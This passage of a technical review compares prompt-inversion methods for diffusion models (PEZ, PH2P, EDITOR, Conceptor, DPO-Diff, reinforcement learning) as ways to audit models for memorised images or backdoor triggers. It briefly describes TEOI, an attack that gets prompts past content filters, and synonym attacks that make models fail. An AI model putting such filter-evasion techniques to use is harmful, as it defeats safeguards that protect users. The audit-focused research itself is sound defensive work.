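The condition that every draw succeeds is not differentiable, so the optimiser minimises the denoising loss plus $\lambda$ times the divergence, adjusting $\lambda$ as it goes. It stops when pictures generated from sampled noise pass the SSCD test. If they never do, the score is infinite. Ma and colleagues also measure the error in the predicted image instead of the predicted noise, which multiplies the squared noise error by $(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t$. This gives more weight to very noisy steps, where the model determines the overall layout, and it made the search more stable.

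For text-to-image models, the measure also searches for a prompt, so it does not need the original caption. The search learns a weighted mixture of vocabulary tokens at each of the 75 free positions, much as Wang and colleagues do. The supplement to *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* reports that such mixtures reproduced memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1.4, including two that the researchers had not known were memorised. In the setting that worked best, however, replacing the mixtures with single tokens produced completely unrelated images. Ma and colleagues kept the mixtures because a developer checking for the worst case does not need a readable prompt.

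Among images from LAION, Stable Diffusion's training collection, the ones with the lowest InvMM scores were exactly those the model had reproduced in random samples. But the score depends on the settings. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they could make Stable Diffusion reproduce any image by dropping the divergence term, and they treat images that fail under their default settings as insignificant.

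A low score does not show that an image was in the training data either. Ma and colleagues trained a model on face photographs and tested it on others they held out. The model reproduced some of the held-out faces almost identically, and a few had very low scores. Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that easy recovery may be evidence that a picture was used in training. The held-out faces are a reason for caution, especially when the training data contain many similar pictures. The negative control for a single photograph should therefore include similar photographs as well as unrelated scenes from COCO.

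## Turning an optimised vector into words

A successful search over text embeddings produces vectors that no user can type. To find out whether a prompt could produce the same image, the auditor has to convert these vectors into real tokens. The obvious method is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. This works only for vectors at the encoder's input, because the vocabulary has no list of output vectors to compare with.

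Projection is quick, but the projected prompt usually no longer produces the concept. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain et al., 2023) cites earlier work on language models in which projecting a well-trained soft prompt made it perform much worse. *EDITOR* (Li, Xia et al., 2025) reports that the cosine similarity between the optimised and projected embeddings was often only 0.167, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

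### Why the nearest token is often the wrong one

Consider a vocabulary of three tokens, each a vector of two numbers: A = (0, 0), B = (1, 2) and C = (−2, 1). Suppose that the loss for a one-token prompt $(x,y)$ is

$$L(x,y)=4(x-1)^2+\tfrac14y^2 .$$

A free search ends at (1, 0), where the loss is zero. The nearest token, A, is at a distance of 1 and has a loss of 4. Token B is twice as far away but has a loss of only 1. Projection picks A, the worse token, because it counts distance equally in all directions, while moving away from (1, 0) along $x$ raises the loss sixteen times as much as moving the same distance along $y$.

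The real vocabulary has the same problem, because 49,408 tokens are very few in 768 dimensions. Having one token for every combination of positive and negative coordinates would take $2^{768}$ tokens. An optimised vector is therefore usually far from every token, and projection moves it a long way without taking the loss into account. Projection also treats each position separately, but the encoder combines the positions, so the best token in one position can depend on the token in another.

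### PEZ

Some earlier methods project the prompt onto the nearest real token after every gradient step, which can stop the search from moving at all. In the example, the gradient of the loss is $(8(x-1),\,y/2)$, which is (−8, 0) at token A. A step size of 0.1 moves the prompt from A to (0.8, 0). That point is still closer to A than to B, so projection returns the prompt to A, and the next step does the same.

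Wen and colleagues' method, PEZ, avoids this by keeping a continuous copy of the prompt, $P$, which remembers all the earlier steps. Each pass through the loop projects the copy onto real tokens, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the copy:

$$P'=\mathrm{Proj}_E(P),\qquad g=\nabla_{P'}L(P'),\qquad P\leftarrow P-\gamma g .$$

Here $E$ is the table of token embeddings and $\gamma$ is the step size. After the last pass, PEZ projects $P$ once more and returns the tokens.

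Suppose the continuous copy starts at $P=(0.6,\,0.8)$. Its squared distances to A, B and C are 1.0, 1.6 and 6.8, so the projected prompt $P'$ is A, where the loss is 4 and the gradient is (−8, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the copy moves to (1.4, 0.8), where the squared distances are 2.6, 1.6 and 11.6. The projected prompt is now B, and the loss has fallen to 1. If the search had computed the gradient at $P$ instead, the copy would have moved towards (1, 0), which projects to A.

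PEZ can move away from a good token after finding it. The gradient at B is (0, 1), so each step lowers the copy's second number by 0.1, and after three steps the copy is closer to A again. Since the published algorithm returns the tokens from the last pass, an auditor would do better to keep the tokens that had the lowest loss in any pass.

In the main experiments, Wen and colleagues used prompts of eight tokens, 3,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.1. PEZ worked with learning rates from 0.001 to 100. At low rates, the two baselines that projected after every step did little better than a random prompt, as the example would suggest.

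### A loss that never uses the diffusion model

To find a prompt for a picture $x$, Wen and colleagues compare CLIP's vector for the prompt, $f(P)$, with its vector for the picture, $g(x)$:

$$L(P,x)=1-\cos\bigl(f(P),g(x)\bigr).$$

This loss takes little compute because it needs only CLIP's two encoders. Wen and colleagues tested the prompts in Stable Diffusion 2, using 100 pictures from each of four collections and five runs. They measured the similarity between the original and generated pictures with a larger CLIP model not used in the search. On pictures from LAION, PEZ scored 0.697, only slightly above the 0.689 for a method that projected after every step.

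Soft prompts optimised on the same CLIP loss scored only 0.408, which is surprising because Stable Diffusion 2 uses the same text encoder as the CLIP model in the search. A likely explanation is that the CLIP loss depends on a single summary vector for the prompt, while the U-Net receives the whole sequence, so free vectors can lower the loss without giving the U-Net anything useful. Hard prompts can also overfit to CLIP. Longer prompts always reduced the loss, but the pictures did not keep improving, and Wen and colleagues found that 16 tokens worked best.

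The main difficulty for an auditor is that the search doesn't use the U-Net. Suppose two models have the same text encoder, but one is clean and the other has a U-Net trained to draw a hidden character. Given the same picture and starting tokens, PEZ would return the same prompt for both. The prompt describes the picture in terms that CLIP recognises and doesn't reflect what either U-Net has learned. This limitation comes from the CLIP loss, since the PEZ loop works with any differentiable loss.

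### PH2P

*Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting* (Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses the denoising loss instead. Its method, PH2P, searches for the real tokens that minimise this loss for the target picture.

The gradient now passes through the U-Net and then the text encoder, so it depends on what the audited model has learned. It is also harder to use, because it becomes very small by the time it reaches the token embeddings and the loss varies with the random noise and time step.

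Mahajan and colleagues reduce both problems by choosing which time steps to use. They took a generated picture of a cabin on a snowy mountain and compared the denoising loss under its original prompt with the loss under "Two dogs playing". The two losses were almost the same up to a time step of about 400 and separated above that, where the latent contains more noise. When there is little noise, the picture is still visible in the latent, so the U-Net hardly uses the text. PH2P therefore samples only time steps of 500 and above, the early part of generation. Including less noisy steps as well added no new information about the picture's content to the prompts.

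PH2P uses the same delayed projection as PEZ, computing the gradient at the real tokens and updating a continuous copy. It calculates the updates with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss.

Mahajan and colleagues tested PH2P on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using five random seeds and 500 pictures from the validation sets of COCO and SUN, a collection of scenes. The table gives their COCO results. LPIPS uses a neural network to measure the visual difference between two pictures. A lower distance from the target is better, and a higher distance among the generated pictures means more variety.

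| Method | CLIP similarity to target | LPIPS distance from target | LPIPS distance among outputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PEZ | 0.72 | 0.477 | 0.417 |
| PH2P | 0.77 | 0.462 | 0.435 |
| PH2P with all time steps | 0.72 | 0.479 | 0.423 |
| PH2P with Adam instead of L-BFGS | 0.65 | 0.501 | 0.400 |

On SUN, CLIP similarity was 0.77 for PH2P and 0.70 for PEZ. These are clear gains, especially since CLIP similarity resembles PEZ's own loss. But changing the loss was not enough (last two rows). PH2P only matched PEZ on CLIP similarity when it used all time steps, and did worse than PEZ when it used Adam. An auditor who combines the denoising loss with a standard optimiser may get worse prompts than they would with a CLIP loss.

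PH2P's prompts were also somewhat more like human captions than PEZ's. BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words in two texts, gave an F1 of 0.820 for PH2P and 0.802 for PEZ. The prompts are still lists of words rather than sentences. For a picture of an old Volkswagen, part of the PH2P prompt was "converted volkswagen rat headlights".

The experiment used ordinary photographs and had no negative control, so it does not show whether PH2P finds better prompts for concepts a model has learned than for those it has not. PH2P also leaves out the less noisy time steps, which may make it harder to find a memorised photograph. Those steps determine the fine details, which may be all that distinguishes the photograph from another picture of the same subject.

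### Ranking replacement tokens by gradient

PEZ and PH2P move a continuous copy of the prompt through the space between tokens. Gradient-ranked token replacement instead keeps the prompt made of real tokens throughout and uses the gradient to choose which tokens to try next. Wen and colleagues trace this approach to HotFlip and to AutoPrompt, which applied it to prompts for language models.

Suppose that position $k$ currently holds a token with embedding $e_k$, and that the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding is $g_k$. The first-order estimate of the loss after changing the token to $v$ is

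$$\widehat L_v=L+(e_v-e_k)\cdot g_k .$$

One backward pass gives the gradients for all positions. The search can then estimate the loss for all 49,408 tokens at a position with one matrix multiplication. It runs a forward pass for each of the tokens with the lowest estimates and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss.

The forward passes are necessary because the estimate assumes the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the new token. In the three-token example, the prompt starts at A with a loss of 4 and a gradient of (−8, 0). The estimate for B is 4 − 8 = −4, but the actual loss is 1, and the loss can never be negative. For C, the estimate is 20 and the actual loss is 36.25. Both estimates are too low, but they still rank the tokens in the correct order.

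If we add a token D at (3, 0), its estimated loss is 4 − 24 = −20, the lowest of all, but its actual loss is 16. A search that picked the token with the lowest estimate would make the prompt worse, while one that ran forward passes for both D and B would choose B. Tokens far from the current one are the most likely to have misleading estimates. An unusual trigger may well be among them, and the search will miss it if its estimated loss is too high to make the short list.

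Testing more candidates reduces this risk but takes more computation. Ten candidates at each of 75 positions would need 750 forward passes per round of replacements. With the denoising loss, the search should use the same noise and time steps for every candidate. Otherwise, a token may score best only because its noise and time steps made denoising easier.

The gradient ranking may add little in practice. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) compared GCG, a later version of this technique, with random search for recovering prompts from images. The two performed about equally well with 512 candidates per step. PEZ improved more slowly at first but overtook both within the first 100 of its 3,000 steps. The gradient ranking might help more with a particular diffusion model's loss, but any claim that it does needs random replacement as a baseline.

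### Training a model to translate embeddings

Li and colleagues train a second model to convert embeddings into text instead of using projection. Their method, also called EDITOR, starts by captioning the target picture and encoding the caption. It then optimises the text encoder's output so that the generated picture matches the target, with the starting noise held fixed. The second model then generates a prompt from the optimised embedding.

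A correction model then improves the proposal. It receives the optimised embedding, the current text and that text's embedding, and writes a new version. After several rounds, EDITOR keeps the text whose embedding is closest to the optimised one. Li and colleagues trained the translation system on texts paired with their embeddings from the audited model's encoder.

The cosine similarity between the optimised embedding and the embedding of the final text was 0.737, compared with 0.167 for projection, and the distances were 11.4 and 32.9 respectively. PEZ and PH2P optimise the encoder's input while EDITOR optimises its output, so the results may not be fully comparable. A similarity of 0.737 also means that the conversion to text lost a substantial part of the optimised embedding.

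EDITOR can return a fluent, sensible description even when the search has found something strange, because the search begins with a caption and the translation model learned from ordinary text. That model is also unlikely to propose a trigger that is a meaningless string. The auditor therefore needs to generate pictures from both the starting caption and the final prompt. If both work equally well, the optimised embedding contributed nothing.

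*Misalignment Attack on Text-to-Image Models via Text Embedding Optimization and Inversion* (Du, Liu and Zhou, 2025) presents TEOI, an attack on prompt filters that also optimises embeddings and then converts them to text. For diffusion models, TEOI uses the denoising loss and projection. Only its version for an older kind of image editor uses a trained translator. Du and colleagues report that projection hardly changes the resulting picture, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. The results may differ because TEOI projects after every update, which keeps its vectors close to real tokens.

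### What lies next to a working vector

Translating an optimised vector into words, even perfectly, helps only if the vector behaves like words. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models* on 40 concepts, some of them common categories such as dogs and bicycles, and others particular objects such as a specific vase. For each concept, they learned four new token embeddings from eight pictures, much as in Textual Inversion.

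They did this for three models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, an object detector called OWL-v2, and a CLIP-type classifier. Each search started from one of ten anchor words and had to stay near it. With $v$ for the learned vector and $y(w)$ for the embedding of word $w$, the limit was

$$\frac{\lVert v-y(w_a)\rVert_2}{\min_{w\ne w_a}\lVert y(w)-y(w_a)\rVert_2}\le\delta .$$

The denominator is the distance from the anchor $w_a$ to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary. Trabucco and colleagues used four values of the limit $\delta$, between 0.1 and 1. They ran a 1,000-step search for each combination of 40 concepts, ten anchors, three models and four limits, for a total of 4,800 searches.

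Performance stopped improving at $\delta=0.5$. At that limit, the vector stays within half the distance to the nearest other word, so the anchor is always the closest token and projection would return it whatever concept the vector produces. In one example, the nearest word to a vector was "cat", but Stable Diffusion drew a vase.

The choice of anchor made no major difference. Vectors near unrelated words worked as well as vectors near the concept's own name, so an auditor who reads off the nearest word may learn only where the search started. An unrelated nearest word also doesn't mean that the concept has no name. A search for sombreros succeeded right next to "strawberry", even though "sombrero" is an ordinary word.

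A generated picture counted as a success if a CLIP classifier chose the right concept for it from the ten in the same collection. This measure was fairly coarse, because the classifier could recognise a vase but did not check every detail of the particular vase. On real pictures, the classifier chose correctly 89 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the collection.

Trabucco and colleagues compare these vectors to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes calculated to make a network give a chosen output. In a control that supports the comparison, they added small random changes to the embeddings of ordinary words, and the words kept almost all of their effect. Most embeddings near "cat" therefore still mean "cat", but the optimiser finds unusual directions in which the meaning changes.

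The effect also appears late in the text encoder. Trabucco and colleagues cut off the encoder after different numbers of layers and generated pictures using only the layers before the cut. With only the early layers, the vector near "strawberry" still produced strawberries, and the sombrero appeared only when they included the final layers. An auditor could use the same test to look for such vectors, although they did not develop it into a detector.

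### Whether a vector works in another model

If an optimised vector had a meaning like that of a word, it should keep some of that meaning in another model. The three models use different embedding spaces, so Trabucco and colleagues first built a linear map between each pair. They fitted it to more than 40,000 words that both models share. With the source model's word embeddings as the rows of $Y$ and the target model's as the rows of $X$, least squares gives

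$$T=(Y^\top Y)^{-1}Y^\top X .$$

The embeddings of real words passed this test. Even when the researchers fitted the map without the tested words, the mapped embeddings worked nearly as well as the target model's own. Optimised vectors that had to stay close to an anchor usually lost most of their effect when mapped. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network did not help, so the problem seems to lie in the vectors rather than the map.

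Without the distance limit, some of the effect transferred. Across the four collections, vectors trained on Stable Diffusion reached at most 59 per cent of the classifier's normal performance and 28 per cent of the detector's. Vectors trained for classification reached up to 84 per cent of normal performance when used to generate pictures. These best results came mainly from common categories, and the details of particular objects did not transfer.

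These models perform different tasks, so the experiment is weaker evidence about two versions of Stable Diffusion that share an encoder. Poor transfer also isn't evidence against a hidden concept, because if only one model has learned a character, even the correct trigger should fail in other models. Transfer is more useful for testing what a vector means than for testing whether a model contains the concept.

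### Restricting the vector to a mixture of words

Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, obtained more readable results by restricting the search. Their method, Conceptor, allows only a weighted mixture of existing token embeddings:

$$w^*=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_iw_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge0,\qquad n=50 .$$

Conceptor trains a small neural network that takes a token's embedding and returns its weight, rather than learning a separate weight for each token in the vocabulary. Tokens with similar embeddings therefore tend to get similar weights. The training loss is the denoising loss plus a penalty of $0.001\,[1-\cos(w^*,w_N)]$, where $w^*$ is the mixture of the 50 tokens that contribute most and $w_N$ is the mixture of all the tokens. The penalty keeps the two mixtures close, so that little is lost when Conceptor discards the other tokens.

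Chefer and colleagues studied 188 concepts, including professions, emotions, everyday objects and complex scenes. For each concept, they used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 training pictures from a prompt that names it. To test whether a mixture was faithful to the concept, they generated pictures from another 100 seeds, once with the original prompt and once with the mixture, and compared the results.

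The average CLIP similarity was 86.2 for Conceptor and 79.1 for PEZ, on a scale where 100 means identical. FID over the whole set was 9.8 for Conceptor and 18.2 for PEZ. The FID between the training and test pictures, both generated from the original prompts, was 7.1, so Conceptor's mixtures came fairly close to the best expected result. On the professions alone, CLIP similarity fell from 87.0 to 78.0 when the weights were learned directly instead of through the network, which gave the optimiser more freedom.

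Chefer and colleagues tested interpretability with a user study on eight concepts. Participants saw six pictures and three sets of words, and chose the set that best described the pictures. They chose Conceptor's words in 70 per cent of 160 responses, a caption from the BLIP-2 model in 26.9 per cent, and PEZ's words in 3.1 per cent. This shows that people found Conceptor's words a good description of the pictures, but not that they could have predicted the pictures from the words.

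The mixtures were also fairly stable. Across three sets of training pictures and three initialisations, 72 to 80 per cent of the ten most important tokens stayed the same. Trabucco and colleagues, by contrast, found vectors near almost any word. The two results are compatible because an unrestricted vector can point in directions that a small mixture of words cannot.

A readable mixture is still a soft prompt, because it puts the sum of 50 embeddings at one position, which no sequence of typed tokens does. The words can also have different effects together than alone. In the mixture for "bridge", the token "link" added a solid connection between the two sides, but on its own it produced Link, the video game character.

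Conceptor also explains concepts whose names the researchers already know, so the experiments do not show whether it can find a hidden one. To explain a single picture, Chefer and colleagues removed tokens from the mixture one at a time and kept those that the picture depended on. For one picture of a snake, the remaining tokens were "twisted" and "gecko". A mixture that produces a suspected character may likewise combine ordinary parts, so this search needs a negative control too.

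### Reproduction, a working prompt and the training trigger

These experiments test for three different kinds of success, and one does not imply the others. A search may find a vector that reproduces a concept, real tokens that reproduce it, or the trigger used in training.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on pictures of a cartoon fox, always with the invented word "zorvex" in the caption. If an embedding search finds a vector that makes the model draw the fox, it has reproduced the concept. If PH2P then finds a prompt that makes the model draw the same fox, such as "orange fox cartoon scarf", the auditor has a working prompt but may still not know the training trigger, "zorvex".

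To confirm that the vector reproduces the fox, the auditor compares pictures from several seeds with reference pictures. Trabucco and colleagues test for this with a classifier, and Chefer and colleagues do so by comparing pictures. A vector can pass this test even when no prompt is known to work, as happened with the memorised photographs in pruned models.

An auditor who finds a working prompt should type it into the ordinary interface and generate the pictures again. Optimised prompts often contain fragments of words run together, and the tokeniser may split that text into different tokens from the ones the optimiser found. The auditor can then delete one token at a time to see which ones matter. Wen and colleagues found a prompt for a surfer in which the apparently irrelevant token "regrann" was essential, while "assaulted" was not.

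It also helps to run the working prompt on the base model from before fine-tuning. If the base model draws the same fox, the words describe something it could already compose. If only the fine-tuned model does, the prompt depends on something fine-tuning changed. Even then, the training captions may have used different words.

Confirming the training trigger directly requires the training captions or someone who knows them. Matching pictures are weak evidence that a prompt is the trigger, because very different prompts can produce similar pictures. Wen and colleagues used PEZ to compress long prompts and found that three or four tokens could still produce pictures very similar in concept to the originals.

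*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* comes closest to testing whether a search recovers the original words, although it used ordinary prompts rather than hidden triggers. Prompts from PRISM, which needs no gradients, had an average cosine similarity of 0.440 to the originals. BLIP-2, a captioner that does not use the diffusion model, scored 0.397, higher than the gradient search PEZ at 0.346. With an invented trigger such as "zorvex", finding words with a similar meaning would not help, and nothing would lead a captioner to produce the trigger itself.

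## Gradient search compared with reinforcement learning

An auditor who has only a name for a suspected concept has no example pictures for the denoising loss, so the search has to generate pictures and score them. Wang and colleagues do this with gradients in a method called DPO-Diff. Reinforcement learning does it without gradients, by generating pictures from many prompts and making the word choices that scored well more likely. It requires neither the model's weights nor a differentiable score, but it usually has to generate far more pictures.

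### The shortcut text gradient

Backpropagating through all 50 denoising steps would need about 750 gigabytes, so DPO-Diff records gradients for only $K$ of them. From the latent $z_s$ that those steps reach, it estimates the finished latent directly:

$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_s-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,\hat\epsilon_\theta(z_s,s)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}} .$$

To estimate the clean picture, the search takes the formula that mixes a picture with noise, substitutes the predicted noise for the true noise, and solves for the picture. The decoder turns the estimate into pixels, CLIP scores them, and the gradient passes back through the estimate and the recorded denoising steps to the prompt.

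Wang and colleagues set $K=1$. The earlier steps still use the current prompt, but the gradient doesn't account for how a different prompt would have changed them, so it may not help much in finding a concept that the model has to establish in the first few steps. Wang and colleagues took the gradient between steps 15 and 25 of 50 because it was much smaller near the start and end. They suspect the latent is too noisy at the start and the picture is almost final by the end.

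To choose words, DPO-Diff uses a technique known as the Gumbel-softmax. Each candidate word $i$ for a position has an adjustable weight $\alpha_i$, and the search draws a random number $g_i$ for it from the Gumbel distribution. The text encoder receives the mixture

$$\tilde e=\sum_i \pi_i e_i,\qquad \pi_i=\frac{\exp(\log\alpha_i+g_i)}{\sum_j\exp(\log\alpha_j+g_j)} .$$

If the search took the word with the largest $\log\alpha_i+g_i$, it would pick word $i$ with probability $\alpha_i/\sum_j\alpha_j$. With weights of 3 and 1, for example, it would pick the first word three times in four. The softmax replaces this choice of a single word with a smooth mixture of words, and the random numbers $g_i$ make the search keep trying different mixtures.

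GPT-4 generates the candidates, with at most five substitutes for each word. A 12-word prompt therefore has at most $6^{12}$, or about 2.2 billion, combinations, compared with about $2\times10^{56}$ for twelve freely chosen tokens. This restriction makes the search feasible but excludes almost every trigger unrelated to the prompt.

Wang and colleagues also tried to optimise continuous embeddings, but the search failed to converge even on toy examples. They think the gradient is too noisy for such a large space. Kowalczuk and colleagues succeeded with an embedding search, but they had the target photograph and used the denoising loss, so their result is little evidence of how well such a search would work with only a score for the finished picture.

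After 20 gradient steps, DPO-Diff draws 20 prompts from the learned probabilities and improves them by evolutionary search. It keeps the ten best, changes some of their words at random, combines parts of different prompts and scores the results. It repeats this for two rounds.

In the first of two tasks, Wang and colleagues used DPO-Diff to replace words with synonyms and find prompts that Stable Diffusion fails to follow. Human judges counted 44 per cent of these attacks as successful, after excluding prompts whose meaning had changed.

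The second task was to make pictures follow the prompt more closely. Here DPO-Diff leaves the user's prompt alone and searches for a negative prompt, which takes the place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance. With a guidance scale of 7.5 and a negative prompt $n$, the guidance formula becomes

$$\tilde\epsilon=7.5\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-6.5\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,n),$$

so the negative prompt has almost as much weight as the prompt itself, with the opposite sign. Filling it with antonyms pushes the picture towards what the user asked for.

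Part of the improvement came from the word lists alone. On prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of user-written prompts, randomly chosen antonyms in the negative prompt lowered the average CLIP loss from 0.874 to 0.858, while random synonyms in the ordinary prompt left it at 0.875. An auditor has to make a concept appear, mainly by finding the right words for the ordinary prompt, so the success with negative prompts may not carry over to auditing.

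### Learning from a score alone

In reinforcement learning, a policy, usually a small language model, writes the prompt one token at a time. It samples each token from the probabilities $\pi_\theta(z_t\mid z_{<t})$, which depend on the tokens already written. The image model makes a picture from the finished prompt $z$, and a scoring program returns a numerical reward $R(z)$. Training adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ to raise the average reward, $J(\theta)=\sum_z\pi_\theta(z)R(z)$.

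The image model affects only $R$, which does not depend on $\theta$. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient of the average reward is itself an average, $\mathbb E[R(z)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z)]$. The policy-gradient method estimates it from $N$ sampled prompts:

$$\hat g=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}(R_n-b)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\bigl(z^{(n)}_t\mid z^{(n)}_{<t}\bigr).$$

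The baseline $b$ is a typical reward. The update makes a prompt's tokens more likely if the prompt scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below. Subtracting a constant $b$ reduces noise but does not change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all prompts always sum to one. Suppose two prompts earn rewards of 0.80 and 0.82. Without a baseline, the update pushes both up by nearly the same amount. With a baseline of 0.81, it pushes the better prompt up and the worse one down.

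This estimate extracts much less information from each picture than backpropagation does. One backward pass gives a separate derivative for each of the 59,136 numbers in the text embedding, while each picture's reward is a single number, so training needs many rewarded pictures to determine which tokens mattered.

The difference is greatest when almost every prompt earns nothing. Suppose that the reward is 1 if the hidden concept appears and 0 otherwise, that the trigger is a single token, and that the policy starts with all 49,408 tokens equally likely. The chance of drawing the trigger is $p=1/49{,}408$. Without a baseline, one picture's contribution to the gradient for the trigger's logit (its score before the softmax) is $1-p$ when the policy draws the trigger and zero otherwise. The standard deviation of this contribution, divided by its mean, is

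$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)^3}}{p(1-p)}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\approx222 .$$

Averaging over $N$ pictures divides the noise-to-signal ratio by $\sqrt N$, so the noise exceeds the signal until the search has generated about 49,000 pictures. A run of 1,000 pictures has a 2 per cent chance of including at least one success. In the other 98 per cent of runs, every reward is zero, so a baseline equal to the average reward is also zero and the policy does not change.

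Until the first success, such a search is random guessing. Going through the vocabulary in order would find the token after about 24,700 pictures on average, half as many as guessing with repeats. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that starts to rise before the prompt is fully right. Gradient search also depends on a partial signal, but it can find one at points between real tokens, which a policy never tries.

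### RLPrompt and Promptist

In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) developed an early version of this approach for language models. Their policy is a small trainable network inserted into distilGPT-2, a compact language model whose weights stay frozen. The policy generates prompts of two or five tokens that help another model classify text or rewrite it in a different style. They trained the policy with soft Q-learning, which estimates the reward each token choice is likely to lead to. They chose this method after finding in preliminary tests that it often did better than common policy-gradient methods.

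Most prompts earned some reward, but the rewards were hard to learn from because a prompt can score well just by being tested on an easy input. Deng and colleagues therefore compared each reward only with those of other prompts for the same input, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Without this step, training on the style task collapsed easily until they rescaled the rewards by hand.

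On seven classification datasets, with 16 training examples per class, RLPrompt's average accuracy was 75.8 per cent. AutoPrompt, which uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, averaged 56.7 per cent, and soft prompts trained by gradient descent averaged 69.2 per cent. Gradient methods therefore do not always outperform reinforcement learning, at least when the reward gives partial credit. This result may not carry over to finding hidden concepts, because many different prompts can improve a language model's performance, while a hidden concept may have only one trigger.

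RLPrompt's best prompts were mostly gibberish. When Deng and colleagues restricted the policy to fluent text, the prompts became readable, but the content-preservation score for the rewritten sentences fell from 72.1 to 52.4. Fluency therefore has to come from the policy's training or from a constraint, not from reinforcement learning alone.

*Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (Hao, Chi and colleagues, 2022) uses reinforcement learning to train Promptist, a system that rewrites a user's Stable Diffusion prompt to get a more attractive picture. Promptist is a GPT-2 model trained first to imitate 90,000 prompts by experienced users, and then with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. A second network predicts the expected reward, which serves as the baseline.

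For an original prompt $x$ and a rewritten prompt $y$, the reward is

$$R(x,y)=f_{\mathrm{aes}}+\min(20\,s_{\mathrm{CLIP}}-5.6,\,0)-0.2\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)} .$$

The first term is the gain in predicted aesthetic score over pictures from the original prompt. The second lowers the reward if the CLIP similarity $s_{\mathrm{CLIP}}$ between the new picture and the original prompt is below 0.28. The third penalises prompts that are much less likely under $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, the policy after imitation training. Hao and colleagues averaged the score over three pictures for each prompt to reduce noise.

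The third term helps keep Promptist's prompts readable, but it would hinder a search for an unusual trigger. If the imitation policy gives a strange token a probability of one in a billion and the new policy raises it to one half, the penalty is $0.2\ln(5\times10^8)$, or about 4.0. Promptist's total reward gains over the original prompts were only between 0.17 and 0.63. An auditor would need either a much larger reward for finding the concept or a weaker penalty, which would allow more gibberish.

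Most of Promptist's aesthetic gain on DiffusionDB prompts came from imitation training, which raised the average aesthetic score from 5.47 to 6.15. Reinforcement learning added another 0.11. It made more difference on COCO captions, which the imitation data did not include, increasing the total reward gain from 0.28 to 0.48. This is some evidence that a policy can learn beyond its examples, although Promptist still typically added art terms to the end of the user's prompt.

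### Direct comparisons

Wang and colleagues compared DPO-Diff with Promptist on prompts that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had followed poorly, 100 from each of three sources. The table gives the average CLIP loss (lower means a closer match to the original prompt) and HPSv2 (a predicted human preference score, where higher is better).

| Measure and source of prompts | Original prompt | Promptist | DPO-Diff |
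|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP loss, DiffusionDB | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| CLIP loss, COCO | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| CLIP loss, ChatGPT | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| HPSv2, DiffusionDB | 48.8 | 54.4 | 62.4 |
| HPSv2, COCO | 50.3 | 50.1 | 61.3 |
| HPSv2, ChatGPT | 53.4 | 59.3 | 67.7 |

Human judges rated how well the pictures followed the prompts. DPO-Diff won or drew in 79 per cent of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1 and 88 per cent on SDXL.

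DPO-Diff improved prompts more than Promptist did by Wang and colleagues' measures, but these results do not show that gradients are better than reinforcement learning. DPO-Diff minimised the same CLIP loss that appears in the table, while Promptist was trained to reach only an adequate CLIP score and then to favour aesthetic quality. DPO-Diff also ran a new search for every prompt and changed the negative prompt, which Promptist cannot do. Promptist is also an early system, and *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports an aesthetic score of 6.57, compared with Promptist's 6.26.

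A second experiment by Wang and colleagues isolated the search method better by comparing random, gradient, evolutionary and combined search on the same word lists, using 30 prompts and four random seeds. Gradient search did better than evolutionary search when the image budget was small, but it levelled off sooner, and evolutionary search overtook it with a larger budget. The combined method did best overall. Wang and colleagues think gradient search levelled off because it drew its final prompts at random from the learned probabilities. In a small set of sensible words, then, the gradient mainly reduces the number of images needed early in the search. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning or a hidden concept.

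The comparison closest to an audit comes from *PROMPTMINER* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tries to recover the prompt behind a generated target picture without access to the model's weights. Its policy adjusts the output of a frozen captioning model, and the final reward is the CLIP similarity between the picture made from the finished prompt and the target. A reward given only at the end makes learning slow, so the policy also earns a reward for progress at each step, $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$, where $\Phi(s_t)$ is a scaled CLIP similarity between the unfinished prompt and the target picture. At the final step, the reward is the picture's reward minus the last $\Phi$.

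If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1, these terms cancel in pairs and the total becomes $R-\Phi(s_0)$. The starting state $s_0$ is the same for every prompt, so the extra rewards don't change which prompt is best. They speed up learning for descriptive words, since adding "orange fox" to a prompt raises its CLIP similarity to a picture of an orange fox. They would not help the policy write the invented trigger "zorvex", because no part of that word should have a high CLIP similarity to the fox.

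After this phase, PromptMiner improves the best prompts by random editing, using about 100 pictures for each phase. On COCO prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reached a CLIP similarity of 0.933 to the target picture, compared with 0.673 for the gradient method PH2P. However, a plain caption from the BLIP model scored 0.858. Unlike PH2P, PromptMiner starts from a captioner, so the gap between the two methods is not due only to the difference between rewards and gradients.

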